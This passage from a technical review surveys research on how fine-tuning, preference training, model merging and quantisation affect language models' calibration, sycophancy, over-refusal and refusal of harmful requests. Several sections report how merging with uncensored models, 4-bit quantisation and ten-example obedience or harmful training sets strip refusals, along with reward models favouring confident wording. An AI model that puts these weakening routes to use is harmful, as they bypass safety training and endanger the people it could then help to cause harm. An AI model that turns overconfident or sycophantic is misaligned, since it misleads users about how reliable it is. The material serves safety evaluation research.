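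Smoothing helped much less in the 3B and 1B versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a very large vocabulary can't concentrate its probabilities enough to become overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. Smoothing can also take a lot of memory, because the software has to keep a score for every token in the vocabulary. With Gemma-2-2B and 8,192 tokens of training text, standard code needed 16 to 28 gigabytes for this step, while Huang and colleagues' code needed 1.2 gigabytes.

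### How much SFT does on its own

A follow-up paper, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), includes results for the base models, so it shows how much SFT changed each model's calibration. The table gives ECE on GlobalMMLU, which has versions of the MMLU questions in 42 languages.

| Parent | Base | OpenHermes | Tülu 3 mixture |
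|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |

In the two larger models, SFT raised ECE by only 0.01 to 0.05. The gap in ECE between official instruct models and their base models is usually much larger, so later stages of training probably add most of their overconfidence. The exception is Gemma-2-2B, whose ECE rose by 0.27 with one dataset and 0.13 with the other, although the two datasets had left it almost equally overconfident on English questions.

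Calibration also worsened in languages that the training data didn't cover. On questions in Yoruba, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate. But SFT improved Mistral's calibration on MMLU-ProX, a harder multilingual test. Its ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13, and its accuracy rose from 24% to 28% or 31%, depending on the dataset.

### Facts the model already knows

The content of SFT data can affect calibration even when the format and amount stay the same. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, by whether the instruct version of Llama-3-8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on six sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones.

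Calibration got worse as the share of known questions in the training data rose, and replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to harm it. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. On questions from other sources, its average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

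When a model already answers a training question correctly, it can lower its loss only by becoming more certain. If it doesn't yet know the answer, its accuracy and confidence can rise together. Many community developers train on general-knowledge answers that a capable parent model could already give, so they may raise the model's confidence without teaching it much.

Deleting examples the model already knows doesn't reliably fix overconfidence. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one science test and worsened it on another. Gekhman and colleagues also found in 2024 that training on new facts can make a model hallucinate more. Wang and colleagues got better results by applying label smoothing only to examples the model already seemed to know. This cut ECE from 0.112 to 0.025 on OpenBookQA and from 0.165 to 0.048 on the harder ARC-Challenge, with slightly higher accuracy on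 both.

### How preference training turns a lean into certainty

Preference training can make a model nearly certain of an answer that people only mildly prefer. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The gap in reward that explains this is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The model that best achieves PPO's goal, which is also the one that DPO aims for, multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

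$$e^{0.85/\beta}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, not the smoothing rate. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a common value, the odds of choosing A grow almost 5,000-fold. If the two answers started out equally likely, the ideal model would choose A more than 99.9% of the time.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this collapse onto one answer carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on a single letter whether or not that letter is correct. For example, the Tülu 3 version of Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.195 after DPO.

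The clearest evidence that DPO harms calibration more than SFT comes from a lineage built on Mistral-7B. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base model, a version with SFT, and a version with both SFT and DPO. The base model and the SFT version were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was clearly overconfident. This is only one lineage, and in the comparison by Xie and colleagues, DPO instead lowered the ECE of an instruct model that was already overconfident. Training one parent on the same preference pairs with several values of $\beta$ would test the collapse explanation more directly.

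### Reward models that favour confident wording

PPO can also train a model to sound sure, if the reward model gives confident answers higher rewards. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to answers from a standard test for reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the confidence score, reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even when the answer was bad.

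The effect on trained models was less consistent. After ordinary PPO, the ECE of a Llama-3-8B model's stated confidence fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. But ECE can fall because accuracy rises, even if the model is no less confident. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average stated confidence of about 98% before PPO and over 99% after it.

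To isolate the reward model's effect, Leng and colleagues ran PPO again with some prompts that asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model could reward a high one. One run used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version retrained to prefer high confidence only on good answers. On a test of common sense, ECE was 0.222 with the ordinary reward model and 0.121 with the retrained one. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.548 and 0.399. Both runs used the same parent and prompts, so the reward model very likely caused the difference. However, few community developers seem to use PPO, so most of their models would inherit their overconfidence from an instruct parent.

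Scoring rules can encourage overconfidence even without a reward model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A blind guess among four options then earns 0.25 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive to guess.

### Sycophantic training

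Training a model to endorse false claims might also make its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B and, despite its title, found no clear effect. Expected calibration error was 0.097 in the original model, 0.099 after supervised fine-tuning on correct trivia answers, and 0.103 after GRPO that rewarded agreement with planted wrong answers. A rise of 0.006 on 1,000 questions could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

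The experiment doesn't rule out an effect either. Training lasted only 750 steps, and the original model had corrected the planted error in two of the three answers Sahoo checked beforehand, so training may not have changed it much. The reward also gave extra credit for confident wording, so even a large rise in ECE would not have shown that sycophancy was the cause.

### The answer depends on how confidence is read

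Most of these results rely on the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters in a multiple-choice question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked their six models about each option in turn and measured confidence in three other ways. The table gives average ECE.

| How confidence is read | Base | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the option is right | 0.10 | 0.29 |
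| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The instruct models were worse calibrated on average with every method of measuring confidence, but the choice of method made more difference than instruction tuning. Even base models were badly calibrated when asked to state a percentage. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that states 80% confidence in each one has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.55. A user who asks a fine-tune how sure it is may therefore get a much worse estimate than its token probabilities would give.

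Testers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that, by this measure, base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but not when they reasoned first. Two fine-tunes could therefore differ in calibration simply because one tends to reason before it answers.

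Chat training may not always make calibration worse. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 base models with their instruct versions on about 420 general-knowledge questions. Many confidence measures were less well calibrated after tuning when the questions were multiple-choice, but some improved when the models had to write the answers themselves.

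That improvement is evidence against a universal decline, but it should be interpreted cautiously. Moore and colleagues tried many measures, so a few could have improved by chance. Accuracy on the open-ended questions also fell after tuning. If a base model was underconfident, its instruct version could get a better ECE just by answering more questions wrongly.

### Repairing a finished model

A developer can reduce overconfidence after preference training with a small amount of further SFT. In calibration-aware fine-tuning, Xiao and colleagues trained four chat models on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They compared this with label smoothing and temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by the same number and never changes which answer the model picks. The table gives ECE on other questions from the same sources.

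| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 |

Calibration-aware fine-tuning worked best on all four models and slightly raised their accuracy. It also helped on a test from a different source, where the Tülu model's ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069. Label smoothing helped much less here than it had for base models during SFT.

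A more aggressive version also trained the models on the text of the questions and added a penalty for calibration error. It raised the Tülu model's accuracy from 62% to 83% on questions from the training sources, but left its ECE at 0.090. On the test from a different source, accuracy rose by only 2 points, so most of the gain was specific to the training sources.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning is a form of SFT on fixed answers, which made base models more overconfident. The effect of this training probably depends on the starting model. A base model's confidence is about right, so pushing it towards certainty makes it overconfident. A preference-trained model is already overconfident, and training on questions with known answers can teach it where it goes wrong. This would also explain why SFT improved calibration so much in the comparison by Xie and colleagues, which started from an instruct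 model.

Most community fine-tunes that start from an instruct model have no such data, and none of these studies measured how their usual data affect calibration. The repair may also help other parent models less, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose models with poor calibration. They left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was already reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

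## What happens to these traits when models are merged?

Merging can restore lost refusals or remove existing ones, and it can undo part of the overconfidence that chat training causes. The result depends on which models are merged, how far each has moved from their shared base model, and which formula combines them. The evidence comes from merges that researchers made themselves. Nobody seems to have measured sycophancy in merged models or audited the safety of the merges that people publish.

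### The arithmetic

A merge computes each new weight from the weights in the same position in the original models. The table shows a merge of two fine-tunes of one parent, each with three weights.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tune A | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Average of A and B | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
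| TIES | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The shares in an average can be unequal. For example, taking three quarters of A and one quarter of B would make weight 1 equal to 1.5.

Task arithmetic uses differences instead. B differs from its parent by −0.4, +0.1 and +0.6, a list that researchers call a task vector. Adding it to A gives a model with the whole of both sets of changes, while the average has half of each. One formula covers both methods:

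$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(W_i - W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ is the parent, $W_i$ is a fine-tune, and $\alpha_i$ sets how much of the fine-tune's change from the parent to include. Setting both $\alpha$ values to 1 gives the task arithmetic row, and setting both to 0.5 gives the average. A negative value subtracts the change, which can remove something the fine-tune learned.

A and B move weight 1 in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel. TIES tries to prevent this in three steps. It first drops each model's smallest changes, here both changes to weight 2. For each remaining weight, it adds up the changes to choose a direction. The changes to weight 1 are +0.8 and −0.4, which sum to +0.4, so TIES chooses the positive direction. It then discards any change in the other direction and averages what is left. This leaves only A's change to weight 1 and B's change to weight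 3.

Versions of TIES differ in that last step. The version described in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) divides by the total number of models, which would give 1.4, 2.0 and 3.3 instead.

Three other methods are common. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, and people often combine it with TIES. SLERP blends models along an arc instead of a straight line, which makes little difference when they are close together. Model Stock mixes the average of $N$ fine-tunes with their parent, and the share of the average is

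$$t = \frac{N\cos\theta}{1 + (N-1)\cos\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the typical angle between the fine-tunes' changes. If two sets of changes are at right angles, $\cos\theta$ is zero and the merge is simply the parent.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Merging relies on the weight at a given position having the same function in every model. This may not hold for two models trained separately, even if they behave identically.

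Suppose a tiny network has two internal units. One takes input $x_1$ and multiplies it by 3, the other takes $x_2$ and multiplies it by −1, and the network outputs their sum, $3x_1 - x_2$. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, so its output is the same. If the two networks' weights are averaged, each unit takes half of each input and multiplies the sum by 1. The merged network therefore outputs $x_1 + x_2$ instead of $3x_1 - x_2$.

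Just ten units in a layer can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. Fine-tunes of one parent start with the same order and usually keep it, so averaging them combines matching units. Their weights also tend to stay close together. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives an upper bound on the error that averaging can add, and this bound grows with the square of the distance between the models.

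*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that most merging methods assume a shared architecture or at least compatible weight tables. Even models from one lineage can fail to meet this requirement. *MergeBench* (2025), a test suite for merging, leaves out long-context training because such training often changes how a model represents word positions, making the model incompatible with others from the same base.

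### Calibration

Base models are much better calibrated than instruct models, so blending the two should recover some calibration. Hu and colleagues tested nine blends of each base-instruct pair, from 10% to 90% instruct model. The table shows some of their results for Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) come from MMLU-Pro, and a higher ToxiGen score means a safer model.

| Share of instruct model | Accuracy | ECE | Instructions followed | ToxiGen |
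|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 40% | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 70% | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The 40% blend is more accurate than both parents and has less than half the instruct model's calibration error. Picking the best of nine blends slightly overstates the result, but the neighbouring blends scored almost the same. The 27B model gained about as much over its instruct version, while smaller models gained less.

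The blends' calibration usually fell between that of their two parents. A few blends beat both parents on accuracy and calibration at once, but by tiny margins. The best example on MMLU-Pro is a Llama-3.1-8B blend with 37.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.057, compared with 37.7% accuracy for the instruct model and an ECE of 0.059 for the base model.

Blending can weaken other abilities, such as instruction following. A blend with 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's instruct version matched that version's accuracy and cut ECE from 0.19 to 0.06, but the share of instructions it followed fell from 73% to 39%. The 40% Gemma blend, the most accurate in the table, followed only about half as many instructions as the instruct model. Extrapolating Gemma past its instruct version, to 1.5 times the full change from the base model, lowered accuracy to 29.5% and raised ECE to 0.61.

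### Is a blend at least as safe as its base model?

The toxicity score worsened much faster than calibration improved. Replacing a tenth of Gemma's instruct weights with base weights recovered 20% of the lost calibration but erased 65% of the instruct model's advantage on ToxiGen. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same change erased the whole advantage.

Hu and colleagues recommend thorough safety tests for any blend, but they also call the base model a "safety floor". They argue that because the base model is already public, a blend adds no new risk and is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

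Their own results don't support this. All nine Qwen blends scored below the base model on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3, compared with 60.3). On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma blends scored higher than either parent (57.2% to 58.8%, compared with 56.2% and 56.4%). These differences are small and could be partly due to chance. But if blending raises accuracy in general, we would expect it to raise WMDP scores too.

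The argument also leaves out how useful a model is to someone planning harm. A base model that rambles is little help. A blend could follow instructions nearly as well as the instruct model and refuse almost as rarely as the base model, which would make it more dangerous than either. Neither safety test can rule this out, because neither measures refusal. In the software that Hu and colleagues used, the standard version of ToxiGen has the model judge whether a statement is hateful, so their scores may not measure the toxicity of what the models write. The Gemma base model and the first five blends all scored 43.2 or 43.3, which suggests that they gave the same answer to almost every question.

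### Refusal when every parent behaves well

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. Later work shows that merges of well-behaved models mostly keep their refusals.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train five versions of each of two instruct models. They trained each version on preference data for a different goal, such as honesty or harmlessness. They then merged each model's five versions using 13 methods, including one of their own. Higher is better in every column, and a higher OR-Bench score means less over-refusal.

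| Model | Safety (SaladBench) | OR-Bench | Hallucination test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 |
| Its five DPO versions | 89.8 to 92.4 | 22.0 to 58.9 | 53.3 to 56.0 |
| Their 13 merges | 88.0 to 92.2 | 28.3 to 70.0 | 53.0 to 59.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.1 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
| Its five DPO versions | 74.8 to 85.4 | 60.8 to 86.1 | 50.6 to 65.2 |
| Their 13 merges | 80.1 to 84.4 | 70.9 to 84.3 | 56.1 to 61.8 |

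No Llama merge lost more than about 3 points of safety, and every Mistral merge was safer than the instruct model. Over-refusal was much less predictable. Merges of the same five Llama models differed by as much as 42 points on OR-Bench, depending only on the merging method and settings. Four of the merges accepted more harmless requests than any of the five models they combined.

Merging did not reliably improve scores on the hallucination test, which is the closest thing to a measure of honesty in these results. Most of the Llama merges scored higher than the instruct model, but all of the Mistral merges scored lower.

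### When the parents pull in different directions

A merge can also keep one model's refusals and lose the other's skill. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to label how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. They merged the two in equal shares, then repeated the experiment with a refuser trained on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, to match the labeller.

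| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused | Jailbreaks refused, equal data | Harmless prompts refused, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refuser | 88.0% | 26.2% | 77.0% | 30.9% |
| Average | 81.1% | 19.0% | 58.8% | 18.1% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 25.7% | 69.2% | 20.9% |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3% | 27.1% | 29.2% | 7.6% |

In the original experiment, every merged model kept the refusal behaviour, but none kept the labelling ability. The labeller was right 77.0% of the time, and no merged model exceeded 12.9%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the merged models must often have given no valid label. They also kept much of the refuser's tendency to refuse harmless prompts, which the original Gemma model did only 7.1% of the time.

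The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so direct opposition between them doesn't explain the loss. But the refuser's changes were four to five times as large as the other model's in every layer. This matters especially for TIES, which keeps large changes and drops small ones. Where the two models moved a weight in opposite directions, the refuser's direction won 73.5% of the time.

Size isn't the whole explanation, because even with equal data, labelling accuracy was only 20.0% with DARE-TIES and at most 10.5% with the other three methods. Averaging also halves both sets of changes, which may damage a precise output format more than a general tendency to refuse. Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the full-data task vectors to the same size before merging, which would separate the effect of size from the effect of how well the refuser was trained.

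### Repairing refusals

Merging can also restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a fine-tune with its original model reduces safety damage and improves performance on the new task. This method needs no safety data, which suits community developers, but the original model must already have good refusals.

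*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) instead combines two task vectors, one for a specialist subject and one for safety training. This made Llama 3 models for medicine and finance substantially safer with little or no loss of expertise.

A simple mathematical model can reconcile these repairs with the damage that Hammoud and colleagues found. Suppose, as in the earlier example about opening words, that a language model refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is its preference for refusing, and that averaging the weights of two models also averages their $m$. The second assumption is at best roughly true for models with similar weights.

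| Models averaged in equal shares | Average $m$ | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Parent (3) and weakened fine-tune (−1) | 1.0 | 73% |
| Two safe models (3 and 3) and a weakened one (−1) | 1.7 | 84% |
| Two safe models (3 and 3) and an uncensored one (−6) | 0.0 | 50% |

The parent refuses 95% of harmful requests and the weakened fine-tune 27%, and an equal blend of the two recovers most of the loss. One strongly altered model can outweigh two safe ones, so a safe majority doesn't guarantee a safe merge. A mildly weakened model does much less harm. Someone merging models would also need to know how far each one leans towards or away from refusing, and even then the merge method can change the result, as DARE-TIES did with the smaller refuser.

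### Sycophancy and published merges

There is no good basis for predicting how sycophantic a merged model will be. It could keep one parent's tendency to stand by its answers when asked "Are you sure?" and another's tendency to flatter, so users would have to test the merged model directly.

Hitit and colleagues came closest to testing community merges. They took 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models and merged random subsets of 2 to 12 of them. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the original model, and its average gain was generally less than 1%. TIES and Model Stock stayed close to the original model, which is unsurprising for TIES because the researchers kept only the largest 10% of changes and then shrank them to a tenth of their size.

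These merges combined real community models at random, whereas people on Hugging Face choose which models to merge, try several formulas and publish the version they like. Song and Zheng note that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, so these choices may favour high scores. The 16 tests that Hitit and colleagues used also cover little of honesty or safety, since they include TruthfulQA but nothing on refusal, sycophancy or calibration. 10a Labs' count of uncensored models includes 547 merges, so some published merges certainly contain models altered to refuse less.

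### Merges of merges

A model's ancestry gets harder to trace each time someone merges an already merged model. Suppose one person averages A with B, another averages C with D, and a third averages the two results. Each original model makes up a quarter of the final one. Averaging A with C and B with D first would produce the same weights, so nobody could tell from the weights alone which merges took place.

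After five rounds of pairwise merging, a model can have 32 original ancestors that contribute about 3% each. The shares become uneven if one model enters more than once. For example, averaging A with B and then averaging the result with A again makes A three quarters of the final model. TIES and DARE also discard some changes, so an ancestor affects only some of the weights.

Written records could fill the gap, but only if every intermediate merge had one. Three rounds of pairwise merging can involve seven merges. If the maker of each merge had an 80% chance of naming both parents, independently of the others, a reader could reconstruct the complete family tree only 21% of the time.

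## What does quantisation change?

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits usually changes its behaviour very little. Rounding to 4 bits typically lowers refusal rates or truthfulness scores by a few points, a smaller drop than fine-tuning often causes, but some small models lose most of their refusals under certain 4-bit methods. Below 4 bits, serious damage is common. Many people who run models at home use quantised copies without choosing to. Ollama, a popular program for this, runs 4-bit versions by default, according to *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026).

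### Rounding the weights

A quantisation program splits each weight table into small blocks and gives each block a scale, $s$. It stores every weight $w$ as a whole number, called a code, and the software multiplies the code by the scale when the model runs:

$$\text{code} = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \text{stored weight} = s \times \text{code}$$

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. A simple 4-bit scheme uses codes from −7 to 7. The largest weight gets code 7, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The four codes are 7, −3, 1 and 0, which stand for 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The table shows the same scheme with more and fewer bits.

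| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.700 | −0.310 | 0.120 | 0.040 | |
| 8 bits | 0.700 | −0.309 | 0.121 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| 4 bits | 0.700 | −0.300 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| 3 bits | 0.700 | −0.233 | 0.233 | 0.000 | 0.113 |
| 2 bits | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.310 |

The steps between values are 18 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4. At 2 bits, three of the four weights round to zero. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block, which is why blocks are small.

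Real methods are more sophisticated. Many GGUF formats search for the scale that gives the smallest total error in each block. GPTQ and AWQ, two other common methods, run some text through the model to find out which rounding errors would affect it most. Makers of GGUF files can do this too. Researchers call this text a calibration set, but this report uses "sample text" to avoid confusion with the other meaning of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

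Two quantised files made from the same parent can contain different weights even if they have the same format name. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and tried to rebuild some of the files. One publisher offered 23 quantised versions of a small Qwen3.5 model, and Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of them with the standard recipe for the named format. In the version labelled Q4_K_M, a popular format, the publisher had kept some weight tables at higher precision than the standard recipe does.

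### Why a small error can flip a refusal

Rounding errors in the weights slightly change the scores a model gives to possible next words. Suppose the opening of a refusal scores 6.1 and the opening of a helpful answer scores 6.0. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the order reverses, and a model that always picks the top-scoring word now answers. The same errors would not change the order if the scores were 8 and 5. The top two options switch places only when the difference between their errors is larger than the original gap.

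With random sampling, the chance of refusal in this example falls only from 52% to 48%, according to the formula from the earlier section on opening words. In tests at temperature 0, the same shift appears as a change from always refusing to never refusing.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model refused to write a phishing message at 16 bits but wrote it at 4. One request isn't enough to tell whether the model became less safe overall, because when a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply, quantisation can change the outcome in either direction. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes earlier findings that compression can make a model more or less likely to refuse.

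Still, ordinary quantisation does nothing to prevent a net loss. It is designed to reproduce the original weights or internal activity as closely as possible, and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this goal does not specifically protect refusal. Even when a method's average error is small, its errors can fall where they are most likely to disrupt refusals.

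### Refusal in GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ files

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most useful test for home users, covering six models with up to 7 billion weights. The table shows the largest change in refusals in either direction, as judged by a language model, and how many versions failed a broader safety check.

| Format | Bits (nominal) | Versions tested | Largest change in refusals | Versions that failed |
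|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points | 1 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points | 1 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points | 3 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points | 4 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points | 5 |

GGUF quantisation to 4 bits or more barely changed how often the models refused. The AWQ and GPTQ versions did far worse at the same nominal bit width. On a separate refusal count, Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, Llama-3.2-3B lost 21 to 23, and Mistral-7B lost 12 to 16. Of the AWQ and GPTQ versions, only those of Qwen2.5-7B seem to have passed the safety check.

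Rounding may not explain all of this gap. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files through Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ files through other software, which may have formatted the prompts differently. Llama-3.2-1B's quality score also rose by 8 points with both AWQ and GPTQ. Rounding errors are unlikely to improve a model that much, so something else probably changed too.

Still, general quality is not a reliable sign that a quantised model refuses as often as it did before. In nine of the 45 quantised versions, quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by at least 12 points. Checking the refusal direction, the internal pattern discussed earlier, didn't help either, because it stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ version tested (a similarity above 0.97).

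### Larger losses outside English

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tests the instruct versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One test uses the same harmful requests in several languages. The table shows the change in the share of safe answers, averaged across the three models, for two methods at each bit width (FP8 and LLM.int8() at 8 bits, GPTQ and AWQ at 4).

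| Language | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.1 points | −0.9 points |
| Korean | −1.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Arabic | −0.8 points | −6.5 points |

An English-only test would have missed most of the damage. The worst case was Llama with GPTQ, whose share of safe answers fell from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic but only from 83.3% to 78.7% in English. Models probably get less safety training in other languages, so they may favour refusing only narrowly there, making their refusals easier for quantisation to reverse. Some of the lost safe answers may have been replaced by nonsense rather than harmful help, because the test counts unrelated answers separately from safe ones.

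Nonsensical responses distorted another result more obviously. With SmoothQuant, a third 8-bit method, Gemma gave only invalid or irrelevant responses, yet its harmful response rate was 100% on two of the English safety tests. Al Hakim and colleagues left this combination out of their later analysis. They also measured social bias and found mostly small changes, in both directions.

### Fewer bits, or more training?

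*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses, but three of its four methods also train the model. AQLM adjusts the model after rounding, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating the rounding, and QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantised parent. Before quantisation, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The table shows its rate after quantisation, using ordinary conversations for the methods that need training text.

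| Bits | AWQ (no training) | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

For the three methods that involve training, going from 8 bits to 4 added less than 2 points, although the rounding became far coarser. Training therefore probably caused most of the rise from 0.3%, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. The extra damage at 3 and 2 bits is easier to attribute to rounding.

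Training can't explain AWQ's 10.5% at 8 bits, which is also hard to reconcile with the tiny changes that Kadadekar and Al Hakim and colleagues found with other 8-bit methods. Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ under six altered sampling settings, where the 16-bit Llama model already complied with 18% to 30% of harmful requests. AWQ raised compliance by an average of 12 percentage points at 4 bits and 10 at 8 bits. The similar increases suggest that something besides rounding differed between the original and quantised models. The table is therefore better evidence that damage grows below 4 bits than of how much damage to expect at 8 bits.

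### What the sample text can do

The choice of text matters enormously when a method trains on it. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary conversations with two sets of ten examples. One set paired harmless instructions with answers designed to make the model obedient, and the other contained harmful requests with harmful answers. These are the rates of harmful compliance for Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits:

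| Method | Ordinary conversations | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The paper's text gives figures that differ from these by up to 12 points for a few combinations, but the pattern is the same. The same pattern held for Gemma-7B, where the rate was 21% to 39% with ordinary conversations and 53% to 70% with the other two sets.

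This resembles the older finding that a few harmful examples can undo safety training. In GPTQ or GGUF quantisation, sample text only helps decide which rounding errors to avoid, so this result doesn't show that the text is as dangerous there. A maker of GGUF files couldn't use it to teach a model to obey harmful requests, but a poor choice of text could leave the model's refusals less protected from those errors.

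In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this milder effect on a related decision. They asked eight instruct models whether a passage contained the answer to a question, then compared each 4-bit GPTQ version's decisions with the original's. The two agreed on 74% of questions when the sample text came from Wikipedia, 83% when it was random questions and answers, and 85% when three quarters of it was questions that left the original model nearly undecided.

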